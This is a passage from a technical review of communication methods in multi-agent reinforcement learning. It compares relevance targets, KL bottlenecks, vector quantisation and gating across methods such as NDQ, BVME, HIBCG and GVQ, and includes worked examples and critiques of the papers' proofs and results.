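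A variant of the pursuit game shows the differences. Pursuer 1 sees four things that pursuer 2 cannot see. Each has two equally likely values, so each is worth one bit:

- the evader's side, east or west of pursuer 2;
- the direction of the evader's velocity, north or south;
- the phase of a lamp that goes on and off in a fixed rhythm;
- random flicker in pursuer 1's camera.

Pursuer 2 must move east or west now, and then it leaves radio range. Ten steps later, it must turn north or south to cut the evader off. The team earns a reward of 10 if both choices are right and nothing otherwise. The evader's velocity does not affect which move is right now, but without it pursuer 2 will have to guess which way to turn later.

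The table shows what the shortest fully informative message would contain under each target.

| Target | Side | Velocity | Lamp | Flicker | Extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the whole episode | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| Value of the situation | no | no | no | no | none |
| Receiver's present action | yes | no | no | no | action predictor |
| Next reward | no | no | no | no | reward predictor |
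| State ten steps later | yes | yes | yes | no | critic that compares states |

### The return and the value loss

The return needs no relevance term of its own. Methods built on QMIX already train their value network with the temporal-difference (TD) loss, which compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

L = E[ ( r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) )² ]

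The messages are inputs to Q, so this loss also trains the sender. If pursuer 2 reaches the turn without knowing the evader's velocity, its best estimate for either direction is 5, while the true result is 10 or 0. A message sent ten steps earlier could have removed that error. For the sender to learn to send that message, pursuer 2 must keep it in memory, and training must carry the error back through all ten steps.

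Discounting reduces the value of such a message. With γ = 0.9, a capture ten steps away has a discounted value of 3.49. Pursuer 2 obtains this value if it knows both the side and the velocity, half of it if it knows one, and a quarter if it knows neither. If the objective subtracts β for each bit sent, sending both is worthwhile up to β = 1.31. If the turn came after forty steps, the limit would be 0.055. A return-based target therefore keeps the velocity in principle, but a β suited to short-term information can remove it from the message.

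Fitting the return also differs from maximising it. Suppose a capture pays 10 in half of the episodes and 20 in the others, and only pursuer 1 knows which. The best moves are the same either way, so sharing this information cannot raise the return, and IMAC's objective does not reward it. Sharing it can still lower the TD loss, because it makes the value estimates more accurate.

### Grouping observations by value or by action

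*Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2020) uses value more directly, giving observations the same code if they have similar values V for the task. This fails completely in the pursuit game, because all four combinations of side and velocity are worth 3.49 by symmetry and would therefore share one code.

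The method nevertheless came close to optimal control on a rendezvous task, in which two agents on a grid try to reach a goal at the same time. Grouping by value suits this task because an agent that knows its own position mainly needs to know its partner's distance from the goal, and value depends on that distance.

The same group later grouped states by optimal action instead of by value. In *Task-Effective Compression of Observations for the Centralized Control of a Multi-agent System* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2023), two states share a message if the same joint action is optimal in both. The group proves that this loses no return when there are at least as many messages as joint actions. Specifying the positions of two agents on an 8 × 8 grid takes 12 bits, but if each agent has five actions, there are only 25 joint actions, which fit in 5 bits.

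The proof covers a central controller that receives messages from either a single sender or a relay that sees every agent's observation. The algorithm must also find the optimal policy under unlimited communication before it can design the messages. With several senders, each estimates its own best action from what it sees, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The proof does not conflict with the loss of the velocity in the pursuit game. The relay sees the whole state and reports at every step, so it can wait until the turn to send information about velocity, but Pursuer 1 cannot send it later. Present actions are a safe target only when the sender can rely on reporting again later, which it can't do if the link may fail or it may forget.

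### NDQ: information about the receiver's choice

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, use the receiver's action without needing the optimal policy in advance. Their method, NDQ, extends QMIX with messages. For sender i it aims to

maximise Σⱼ [ I(Aⱼ; Mᵢⱼ | hⱼ, M₋ᵢⱼ) − β H(Mᵢⱼ) ]

Here Aⱼ is receiver j's action, Mᵢⱼ is the message from i to j, hⱼ is the receiver's own history, and M₋ᵢⱼ is the set of messages j gets from everyone else. The receiver already has the information after the vertical bar, so if a third pursuer has reported the evader's side, the same report from pursuer 1 adds no relevant information.

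NDQ estimates the first term with an extra network q, which predicts the receiver's action from its history and incoming messages:

I(Aⱼ; Mᵢⱼ | hⱼ, M₋ᵢⱼ) ≥ E[ log q(aⱼ | hⱼ, all messages to j) ]

For the earlier sender that reports the wrong side one time in ten, a well-calibrated q has an average log probability of −0.33 nats, although the message carries 0.37 nats of information. The difference is the 0.69 nats of uncertainty that pursuer 2 had about its move before receiving the message. The derivation drops this quantity because it cannot be negative. The bound can therefore be negative even when the message is useful, but training can still raise it by improving the message.

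For the second term, NDQ fixes the noise on every number in a message at a standard deviation of 1. The noise then adds a constant to the entropy, so penalising entropy also penalises the information the message carries about the sender's history, by the same amount up to that constant. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL penalty is μ²/2 nats per number. Numbers that don't help predict the receiver's action drift towards zero, and the sender can leave them out.

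The target depends on the receiver's current policy. If pursuer 2 always moves east, its action has no entropy, so no message can be informative about it. The relevance term alone therefore cannot teach a receiver to start using messages. NDQ adds its communication terms to the TD loss, which can teach this and may also preserve information about later actions.

A second reason to keep the value loss comes from *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which studies what a single agent may discard from a fully observed state. The paper distinguishes a representation that can express the optimal policy from one that preserves the value of every action. Only the second guarantees that Q-learning will find the optimal policy. An agent that keeps only information about the best action may therefore be able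 to represent a good policy but fail to learn it.

A small sensor task illustrates NDQ's objective. Three sensors stand in a row, each scan reduces the reward by 5, and a target gives a reward only if two sensors scan it together. Target 1 is always present, needs sensors 1 and 2, and gives 20. Target 2 appears half the time, needs sensors 2 and 3, and gives 30. Sensor 1 should switch off when target 2 appears, but it cannot detect target 2. Without messages, QMIX averaged 12.5 per step. The best policy gets 20 when target 2 is present and 10 when it is not, an average of 15, so the missing information is worth 2.5 per step.

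With β = 0.001, sensor 3 learned to tell sensor 1 about target 2, and the other links carried no messages. With β = 0.00001, sensor 2 also sent this information. With β = 1, every message fell below the cutting threshold. Wang and colleagues found that NDQ still performed optimally at test time after they removed 80% of the messages. They use "bits" to mean the real numbers in a message, not binary digits.

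They also tested NDQ on six StarCraft maps, with the units' sight range reduced from 9 to 2. On one map, a flying scout sees the enemy and must direct two ground units to it, much as pursuer 1 directs pursuer 2. NDQ outperformed QMIX, most clearly on the maps with more randomness. Cutting 80% of the messages had little effect, but cutting all of them sharply lowered the win rate, so the trained agents were evidently using their messages. The experiments did not compare the action target with another relevance variable in the same system, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from that choice.

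### Predicting the next reward

Another option is to train each message m to help a network predict the team's reward r. Farooq and Iqbal do this by adding −log p(r|m) to their ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. This is easy to train because every step supplies a reward to predict.

The term works poorly when rewards are delayed. In the pursuit game, the next reward is zero whatever the evader does, so an empty message is enough to predict it perfectly. The term is more useful when the team earns a reward at every step, for example for getting closer to the evader. Even then, it can favour information that no agent can act on, such as information about a random bonus.

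A representation trained to predict both actions and rewards can still lose information the agent needs. Rakelly and colleagues analysed training a representation to predict which action led from one state to the next. Such a representation can discard parts of the state that the agent cannot control, even if the reward depends on them. In a small example they constructed, adding the immediate reward to the prediction target still allowed the representation to merge two states that required different actions.

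### Contrasting real and random futures

In *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Karten, Kailas and colleagues (2023) use future states as the target. Their objective adds three terms to the return: a reward for relevant information, a penalty on information about the sender's input, and a penalty on overlap between the symbols of a message.

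The relevance term uses a learned critic f, which scores how well a future state fits the current state s and message m. One future, s⁺, comes from the same episode. The other, s⁻, is a random state. Writing σ for the function that squashes a score to between 0 and 1, training maximises

E[ log σ(f(s, m, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, m, s⁻))) ]

With enough data, the best score is f = log[ p(future | s, m) / p(future) ], which is positive for futures that the message makes more likely. If the evader is equally likely to end up north or south, the best achievable objective rises from −1.39 when the message contains no information about velocity to −0.95 when it includes the velocity. The sender therefore has a reason to include the velocity ten steps before pursuer 2 needs it.

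Karten and colleagues present the expression as a lower bound on mutual information. The bound is true but weak, because both logarithms are negative, so the expression never exceeds zero, and mutual information is never below zero. The expression is useful as a training signal but does not measure mutual information.

The contrastive term also rewards pursuer 1 for sending predictable details that don't matter to the task, such as the lamp's phase, which determines its phase ten steps later. MASIA tends to do the same because it trains agents to reconstruct the whole state from messages. For a single agent, Rakelly and colleagues proved that a representation which best predicts the next state from the current state and action is sufficient for any reward function but can discard only unpredictable details, such as the flicker.

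Leaving out the action weakens that guarantee. In one of their examples, two states lead to the same next states with equal probability if the agent acts at random, but the agent needs to take opposite actions in each to reach the reward. A target that leaves out actions can merge the two states, and the resulting policy received a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.0. Karten and colleagues' critic takes the state and the message as input but not the agents' actions, so it may have a similar problem, although the single-agent proof does not cover messages.

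Karten and colleagues tested their method at a simulated road junction where ten cars see only their own positions. It succeeded more often than four baselines, including one without communication and one that trained messages to reconstruct the sender's input. But the method also builds messages from separate symbols, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive term. The success rate often rose sharply early in training and then dropped. They attribute this to the randomness of early exploration, when few episodes contain a future worth predicting.

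The contrastive term does not require a reward, so an agent can also learn what to communicate from recordings of an expert. Alternating between training on these recordings and ordinary training nearly halved the experience needed in the junction task.

### Does a low value error guarantee relevant messages?

An ordinary value loss would be the simplest choice if it reliably put the relevant information into the messages. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method HIBCG, offers a proof (Proposition 4.3) that it does.

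Let Y be the best joint action, Z the compressed messages and K the number of possible joint actions. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value, across all states, between the best joint action and any other. Let L be the mean squared error between the learned values and the true optimal values. The proof has three steps.

1. For the team to choose wrongly, the learned values must rank another joint action at least as high as the best one. The errors on those two values must add up to at least Δ, so at least one of them is Δ/2 or more. Its square is at least Δ²/4, and the average squared error over all K joint actions in that state is at least c = Δ²/(4K).
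2. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average L can reach c or more in at most a fraction L/c of cases. The team therefore chooses wrongly with probability at most p = L/c.
3. Fano's inequality says that if one can guess Y correctly except with probability p, the remaining uncertainty about Y is at most H₂(p) + p log₂(K − 1) bits, where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty gives

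I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − H₂(L/c) − (L/c) log₂(K − 1)

As L approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches H(Y), so the messages must identify the best joint action. The bound says nothing once L/c exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is practically 1. The error therefore has to be below c, and c shrinks quickly as the team grows. With Δ = 1:

| Team | Joint actions K | L must be below about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 actions each | 125 | 0.002 |
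| 8 agents, 10 actions each | 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 agents, 14 actions each (a StarCraft map) | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 agents, 21 actions each (MAgent) | 1.7 × 10¹³² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³³ |

A useful guarantee needs an even smaller error. For the team of three, L = 0.0001 limits wrong choices to 5% and the missing information to 0.63 bits. If the best joint action has 2 bits of entropy, the bound is above zero only when L is below about 0.0004. For 100 agents, the required error is smaller than any positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

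Duan and colleagues state that the error stayed well below the threshold in their experiments, but they did not measure the gap Δ. A larger gap would help, since c grows with Δ², but no plausible gap is large enough to offset a factor of 10¹³². In many games the gap is zero, and the bound then gives no guarantee. This happens, for example, when two identical pursuers can swap roles without affecting the capture, because two joint actions are then equally good.

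The proof also assumes that L measures the distance to the true optimal values, but the TD loss measures whether successive estimates agree, which is a weaker property. The averaging step requires the training data to cover all joint actions evenly in each state. Agents that are learning to act well concentrate on a few joint actions, and no practical data set covers 10⁸ alternatives per state.

The most serious problem is that the proof treats the chosen action as a function of the messages alone. In HIBCG, each agent also uses its own observation and previous action. If every pursuer can see the evader, the team can have perfect values and choose perfectly while its messages are pure noise. Applying Fano's inequality to one agent at a time repairs this step. Write xᵢ for everything agent i knows without the message, Yᵢ for its best action and Kᵢ for its number of actions:

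I(Yᵢ; Zᵢ | xᵢ) ≥ H(Yᵢ | xᵢ) − H₂(p) − p log₂(Kᵢ − 1)

The message now has to supply only the relevant information that the agent lacks, as in NDQ's objective. The guarantee still covers only the present action, so it does not require pursuer 1 to send the velocity ten steps early.

In some of HIBCG's experiments, the messages carried no information. On MAgent and SMACv2, the KL penalty on messages fell to zero within 200,000 to 300,000 training steps, and removing the messages left the results unchanged to two decimal places. Yet Duan and colleagues report that the TD loss was within 10% of QMIX's in all environments. They explain that each agent's 338-number observation on MAgent already contained enough information to choose an action. They also cite HIBCG's growing lead over QMIX in larger MAgent teams as consistent with the proposition, but the messages were empty, so that lead must have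 come from something else.

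## Setting how strongly messages are compressed

After choosing what a message should be informative about, a designer must decide how strongly to compress it. A bottleneck with Gaussian messages has three settings: the message width, the scale σ₀ of the prior, and the weight β on the KL penalty. Duan and colleagues tested their method, Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding (BVME), in StarCraft battles and varied all three settings.

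### How BVME produces a message

BVME adds a bottleneck to GACG, an earlier method by the same group that learns a sparse coordination graph. At each step:

1. Each agent's network reduces its observation to a short vector, whose width is a fixed share r of the observation's length. With 82 numbers in the observation and r = 5%, the vector has 4 numbers.
2. Two graph layers mix these vectors. In each layer, an agent takes a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors and transforms it.
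3. Two small networks turn the result into a mean μ and a log-variance ln σ² for every number in the message.
4. The agent draws a random sample z with this mean and variance.
5. The agent's value network takes its own observation and z, and outputs a value for each action. QMIX's mixing network combines these values across the team.

Training minimises the sum of GACG's own loss (mostly the TD loss) and β times the KL penalty. The extra networks add less than 5% to the training time.

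Each agent computes z after combining what it received and then uses z itself, although Duan and colleagues call z the message. Agents send each other the inputs to the graph layers. According to the paper's appendix, these layers are 128 numbers wide, so the first exchange sends the short vectors and the second sends 128 numbers. With an 82-number observation, lowering r from 30% to 5% shrinks the short vector from 25 numbers to 4, but the total sent to each neighbour falls by only 14%, from 153 numbers to 132. Elsewhere the paper describes agents sending z to their neighbours, which does not match its equations. The savings it reports are therefore in the width of z and may not be savings in traffic.

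### What the penalty charges

The Gaussian KL penalty for one number is ½ [ (σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²) ]. In the earlier example with μ = 5 and σ = 1, it was 12.5 nats for σ₀ = 1 and 1,297 nats for σ₀ = 0.1. The paper's figures are 25 and 2,599 because its illustration omits the factor of one half and the logarithm. For the narrower prior, this gives 2,600 − 1 instead of ½ × (2,600 − 1 − 4.6). With either calculation, the penalty for the same message is about a hundred times larger under the narrower prior.

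A similar discrepancy matters more to anyone copying the settings, because the effect of β depends on which penalty formula it multiplies. The main text adds up the penalty over all the numbers in a message, while the appendix averages over them and drops the factor of one half. The first version is twice the second for a message of 4 numbers and 12.5 times the second for a message of 25.

### Letting the noise reach the decision

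During training, BVME feeds the noisy sample z into the value network, which Duan and colleagues call on-path sampling. They compared it with an off-path version that computes the same penalty from μ and σ but gives the value network only μ. At a width of 5%, on-path training reached a win rate of 88% on the map 3s5z (three stalkers and five zealots on each side), compared with 82% off-path. On 8m_vs_9m (eight marines against nine), the rates were 80% and 72%.

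Their explanation is that the off-path sender can minimise the penalty by shrinking σ towards zero, while storing as much detail as it likes in μ. The first part is wrong, because the logarithm in the formula makes the penalty grow as σ approaches zero. With μ = 0.8 and σ₀ = 1, the penalty is 0.32 nats at σ = 1, 2.13 nats at σ = 0.1 and 4.43 nats at σ = 0.01. Off-path, σ has no effect on any decision, so the penalty alone determines it and moves it towards σ₀. The penalty then reduces to μ²/(2σ₀²), which depends only on the size of the mean relative to σ₀. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) note in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* that the same happens for a single agent. If the noise is always suspended, the bottleneck becomes an ordinary squared penalty on the network's activations.

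The sender can avoid that penalty by shrinking the mean. Suppose pursuer 1 reports the evader's side as +0.8 or −0.8. If it sends +0.008 or −0.008 instead, and pursuer 2 multiplies what it receives by 100, pursuer 2 makes the same decisions and the penalty is 10,000 times smaller. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) describes the same problem in image coding, where dividing the code by a constant and multiplying the decoder by it leaves the output unchanged. The usual remedies limit the decoder's weights, but the paper instead requires each number in the code to keep a minimum variance across inputs.

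On-path noise closes this escape. With σ = 1, pursuer 2 can infer the right side from ±0.8 about 79% of the time, but from ±0.008 only 50.3% of the time, since multiplying by 100 also magnifies the noise. The sender could shrink the noise along with the mean, but the logarithm charges for that. At the best possible scale, the penalty for one number is

½ ln(1 + μ²/σ²)

This depends only on how large the mean is relative to the noise, which determines how well the receiver can read it. The penalty therefore applies to legibility when sampling is on-path, but only to size when sampling is off-path.

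This gives a better reason to expect on-path training to compress messages, but it does not establish why on-path training won more battles, because noise can help a network in other ways. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) argue that sampling a Gaussian code amounts to adding noise to the decoder's input, which makes the decoder respond more smoothly. Testing BVME with the noise but without the penalty would separate the two effects, but Duan and colleagues did not do this.

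Igl and colleagues point out that noise can also harm reinforcement learning, because it can cause bad actions that end an episode early and it makes value estimates and gradients more variable. They suspended the noise while collecting experience and estimating values, but kept it for part of the policy update. With a bottleneck, this approach outperformed earlier methods on two tests of generalisation. The BVME comparison covers only noise that is always on or always off during training, so a mixture might do better than either.

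### Results at different widths

The main comparison is between BVME with narrow messages and GACG with wide ones. The figures are averages over five training runs. The last two columns give the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average win rate during training.

| Method and width | 3s5z wins | 8m_vs_9m wins | 3s5z area | 8m_vs_9m area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACG, 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% | 0.520 | 0.327 |
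| BVME, 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% | 0.552 | 0.379 |
| BVME, 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% | 0.543 | 0.401 |
| BVME, 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 0.557 | 0.362 |

With 83% fewer numbers per message, BVME won about 5 percentage points more battles on both maps. This advantage disappears at the 10% width, even though a wider message can contain everything a narrower one can. The area under the curve also ranks the three widths differently from the final win rate. Random variation between training runs could explain much of this, since the same method at the same width finished about 4 points lower in the on-path experiment than in this table.

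Duan and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal widths. These are the differences in area, with positive numbers favouring BVME:

| Width | 3s5z | 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.0 | not tested |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 7.5% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12.5% | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 15% | 3.9 | −1.6 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 2.1 |

They describe the pattern as U-shaped, with the largest gains at the narrowest widths. On 8m_vs_9m, the penalty did not help at 12.5% or 15%, where they suspect that a plain projection was already good enough. But on 3s5z, BVME gained as much at 30% as at 5%. This suggests that at least part of the gain comes from a general improvement in training, because a method that helps only by choosing what to fit into a small message should help less when the message is larger.

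Judging by their size, the differences seem to be in hundredths, on the same scale as the areas in the first table. If so, subtracting them gives GACG an area of about 0.325 on 8m_vs_9m at a message width of 5%, compared with 0.327 at 30%. On 3s5z, the areas are 0.517 and 0.520. GACG would then have lost almost nothing from the same 83% cut in width, which conflicts with the paper's opening experiment, where its win rates fell as the messages narrowed.

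Work on a different architecture also suggests that narrow messages need not hurt performance much. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that many methods use one vector both as the message and to choose the agent's own actions. Narrowing the message then also limits what the agent can represent about its own observation, so a test of message width mixes the effect of sending less with the effect of representing less. Their method, SLIM, gives messages a separate pathway. Over four training runs per setting, its performance dropped only slightly as they cut message width from 64 numbers to 1, and it used no KL penalty. BVME and GACG also largely avoid this problem, since their value networks receive the full observation alongside the message.

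Canesse and colleagues also propose a fairer measure of communication than message width alone. They multiply the width by the number of exchanges per step and by the share of the team each agent sends to. BVME's ratio r includes only the width, although BVME's two graph layers need two exchanges.

The benefit was smaller when every agent could communicate with every other. Duan and colleagues added the bottleneck to DICG, which uses a dense graph, at a width of 5%. The win rate stayed at 86% on 3s5z and rose from 80% to 82% on 8m_vs_9m. They reason that an agent with many incoming links can get what it needs by combining several poor messages, while an agent with few links depends on each one. Results from two maps are not much evidence for this explanation, but it is a plausible reason to use the penalty mainly on sparse graphs.

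BVME also outperformed QMIX, whose agents send no messages, on these maps, two larger StarCraft maps, a SMACv2 battle and a game of tag. The maps from the original SMAC are a weak test of messages, as they were for IMAC.

### Two settings that act as one

The paper's main text gives BVME's lower limit on σ as 0.01, but the appendix restricts ln σ² to between −5 and 3, so σ cannot fall below 0.082. All the prior scales that Duan and colleagues tested (0.005, 0.01 and 0.02) are smaller than that. Under the appendix's limit, the noise is always wider than the prior, so the penalty pushes σ down until it reaches 0.082 and stays there. The only part of the penalty that training can still reduce is

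βμ² / (2σ₀²)

The prior scale and the weight then matter only through the ratio β/σ₀². Halving σ₀ has the same effect as quadrupling β. Sorting the paper's nine combinations by this ratio gives a different picture from its grid:

| β/σ₀² | Settings (β, σ₀) | 3s5z wins | 8m_vs_9m wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.5, 0.02 | 88.7% | 78.3% |
| 2,500 | 1, 0.02 | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.5, 0.01 | 92.7% | 81.3% |
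| 5,000 | 2, 0.02 | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 | 1, 0.01 | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.5, 0.005 | 89.9% | 83.2% |
| 20,000 | 2, 0.01 | 91.4% | 85.1% |
| 40,000 | 1, 0.005 | 90.9% | 83.9% |
| 80,000 | 2, 0.005 | 91.5% | 84.0% |

The paper gives the width in this experiment as 5% in the text and 10% in the figure caption. The caption is probably right, because two of the entries match the earlier results for 10%.

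Duan and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the task. β = 0.5 with σ₀ = 0.01 worked best on 3s5z, and β = 2 with σ₀ = 0.02 worked best on 8m_vs_9m. But both combinations have the same ratio β/σ₀², so under the appendix's limit they give almost the same objective. Under the main text's limit of 0.01, the penalty on the mean would still be the same, although the noise could differ by up to a factor of two. Under either limit, the differences in win rate between the two combinations, 3 points on one map and 7 on the other, are weak evidence that the tasks need different amounts of compression.

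When the results are sorted by the ratio, win rates tend to rise with the strength of the penalty, and the strongest setting does well on both maps. The results show no sign of overcompression across a 64-fold range, although the paper also concludes that moderate compression works best. Fifteen of the 18 results beat GACG with 30% messages, which is reassuring for practitioners.

It also raises the possibility that the messages carried very little. Suppose pursuer 1 reports the evader's side with noise of 0.082 and a mean large enough for pursuer 2 to identify the side correctly about nine times in ten. The message carries 0.47 nats of information, but with σ₀ = 0.01 its KL penalty is 91 nats. The noise alone accounts for 31 of these. The other 60 depend on the mean, and at β = 0.5 they add about 30 to that agent's penalty, giving it a strong incentive to send nothing. In HIBCG, the later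 method from the same group, the messages did become empty. For BVME, Duan and colleagues report neither the final KL penalty nor the win rate with messages removed.

### Switching the noise off

When training ends, BVME stops sampling and uses the mean μ, which makes the agents' behaviour more stable. Removing the noise also removes the basis for the limit on information. The earlier noisy report, centred on +0.8 or −0.8 with σ = 0.6, carried 0.68 bits about the evader's side. Without noise, the two values can always be told apart, so the message carries the full bit. If the mean also shifted by 0.001 with the colour of the tile under pursuer 1, the noise would have hidden that shift almost completely, but without it anyone who knows the code can read the shift.

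According to a general theorem in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the mutual information between a continuous input and any layer of a deterministic network is infinite if the network's activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing. For discrete inputs, it is a constant that does not depend on the weights. The theorem does not apply to BVME's networks, because some of their units output zero for a range of inputs and so can discard information. Even so, the KL penalty from training no longer bounds how much information the messages carry. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reaches the related conclusion that mutual information is meaningful only if the network has some way of losing information, such as noise.

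The receiver may still ignore tiny differences between messages, since it learned to act on noisy ones and had little chance to learn what those differences mean. The KL penalty does not measure this limit on what the receiver uses.

Keeping the noise could, in principle, save bits on a real channel. Sending an exact noisy real number would take infinitely many bits, but Theis and Yosri (2021), in *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples*, describe a cheaper way. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate messages. The sender picks one so that its choice follows the intended noisy distribution, and transmits only its position in the list. If the message carries I bits of information, the best such code needs on average no more than

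I + log₂(I + 1) + 4.73 bits

This is 6.2 bits for the 0.68-bit report, most of it overhead. A message carrying 20 bits of information takes about 29 bits, compared with 128 bits for four ordinary 32-bit numbers. The drawback is that the number of candidates to compute grows exponentially with the information, reaching a million or more for 20 bits.

With the noise off, this saving is unavailable, and the cost in bits again depends on rounding, which BVME does not do.

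## Messages counted in bits: codebooks, gates and cut-off messages

To transmit fewer bits, a designer has to restrict the messages themselves, because a KL penalty does not shorten them. The most direct way is to allow only a fixed number of different messages.

### Sending an index instead of a vector

Vector quantisation uses a codebook, a list of K vectors that the sender and receiver both store. Farooq and Iqbal built their method, gated vector quantisation (GVQ), around a codebook of 16 vectors with 64 numbers each. A message takes four steps:

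1. The sender's encoder network turns its observation and memory into a vector z of 64 real numbers.
2. The sender finds the code vector closest to z.
3. It transmits that vector's position in the list, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits.
4. The receiver looks up the position in its own copy of the list and feeds the code vector into its decoder network.

Sending z itself as 32-bit numbers would take 2,048 bits. The codebook occupies only about 4 kilobytes on each agent.

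In the pursuit game, four code vectors are enough to report a direction: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If pursuer 1's encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances to these vectors are 0.13, 1.13, 3.33 and 2.33. The first vector is closest, so pursuer 1 sends its index, using 2 bits, and pursuer 2 uses (1, 0) as the message.

### Training through a hard choice

A small change in z usually doesn't change which code vector is nearest, so the true gradient from receiver to sender is zero almost everywhere. GVQ therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the code vector onto z as if there were no quantisation step. If pursuer 2's loss has the gradient (−0.2, 0.5) at the received vector (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, training moves z from (0.8, 0.3) towards (0.82, 0.25). The message changes only once z is closer to another code vector.

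The copied gradient is only a good guide if z is close to the code vector that replaced it. GVQ therefore adds a loss that pulls the two together:

‖z − sg(c)‖² + 0.25 ‖sg(z) − c‖²

Here c is the chosen code vector, and sg is the stop-gradient operator, which makes training treat its contents as a constant. The first term moves the encoder's output towards the code vector, and the second moves the code vector towards the output. Farooq and Iqbal call 0.25 the commitment cost, although that name fits the first term better, because that term commits the encoder to a code.

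The codebook also has its own update rule, a moving average. After each batch, every code vector keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. If the outputs assigned to (1, 0) keep averaging (0.8, 0.3), the vector moves to (0.998, 0.003) after one update and gradually approaches that average. Under the published formula, a code vector that receives no outputs shrinks towards zero by 1% per update. This may bring it close enough to the encoder's outputs to be used again, or it may stay unused. Farooq and Iqbal report that fewer than 5% of the codes went unused during training, which is less than one code in a list of 16.

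### What is left for the bottleneck to do

A codebook puts a hard limit on the information in a message. With 16 codes, the limit is 4 bits, whatever the value of β, and it still holds when the noise is off at execution. In GVQ, the messages had an entropy of 3.1 bits, so some codes were more common than others. Giving the common ones shorter codewords could in principle reduce traffic by up to 22%.

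GVQ still includes an information bottleneck, but the KL penalty acts on z, before quantisation. The penalty is an upper bound on the information in z, and therefore also on the information in the transmitted index, which cannot contain more than z does. The penalty does not affect the message's length, which would be 4 bits even if z contained no information. It is also very weak in the default settings, where its total weight in the loss is 0.0001.

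Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the index retained 88% of the information in z. Since the index carried at most 3.1 bits, z would have carried no more than about 3.5 bits. They used different estimators for the two quantities, so the ratio is only approximate.

### Deciding when to send

The remaining way to save bits is to send fewer messages. In GVQ, a small gate network computes a number g from the agent's observation, its memory and a summary of recent communication. The agent should send with probability σ(g), where the function σ maps g to a value between 0 and 1. Like the choice of a code vector, this yes-or-no decision gives no useful gradient.

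The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the decision with a smooth approximation during training. It draws two random numbers G₁ and G₀ from a Gumbel distribution and computes

σ( (g + G₁ − G₀) / τ )

The agent sends if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when g + G₁ − G₀ is positive. Because G₀ and G₁ are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, this happens with probability σ(g). With g = 0.4, for instance, the gate opens 60% of the time.

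The temperature τ controls how closely the curve resembles a switch. If g + G₁ − G₀ is 0.7, the output is 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.999 at τ = 0.1. The slope, through which the gate learns, falls from 0.22 to 0.009. Training starts at τ = 1, where almost every decision provides a gradient, and lowers τ to 0.1, where the output is close to a yes or no.

The summary of recent communication has four parts: past messages, bandwidth used so far, an estimate of how much coordination the task needs, and how much earlier messages helped. Removing the coordination estimate lowered success the most, from 38.8% to 34.0%, while removing the record of bandwidth lowered it the least, to 36.9%.

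A gate complicates the counting of bits in two ways. First, silence can carry information. If pursuer 1 always reports an evader it sees, pursuer 2 can infer from silence that pursuer 1 sees none, even though pursuer 1 sent no bits. This inference fails on a radio that loses packets, because a lost report looks like silence. Second, an ordinary radio packet carries addresses and error checks that take far more than 4 bits. On such a link, sending fewer packets would save many more bits than shortening their contents.

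### Holding a budget

Suppose four agents share a budget B of 8 bits per step, enough for two of them to send a 4-bit message. Farooq and Iqbal tried two ways of enforcing such a budget. The first adds a fixed penalty on the average cost C:

0.01 × max(0, C − B)²

This penalty is weak just above the budget. At an excess of 2 bits, one more bit adds about 0.04 to the penalty. If that bit improves the rest of the objective by 0.04, the team settles at 10 bits instead of the budgeted 8.

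The second method charges λ per bit over the budget and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.001 × (C − B))

λ rises while the team exceeds the budget and falls when the team sends less than the budget allows. In the example, λ stops rising once the team no longer exceeds the budget, at about the value of one more bit to the team. IMAC would have needed the same adjustment to enforce its limit on information, but here it is applied to transmitted bits.

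In GVQ's tests, agents exceeded the budget by 8% on average with the fixed penalty and by less than 2% with the adaptive one. With the adaptive penalty, they used 785 bits per episode and had a success rate of 37.9%, compared with 800 bits and 38.8% with the fixed penalty. The adaptive penalty also needed more careful tuning.

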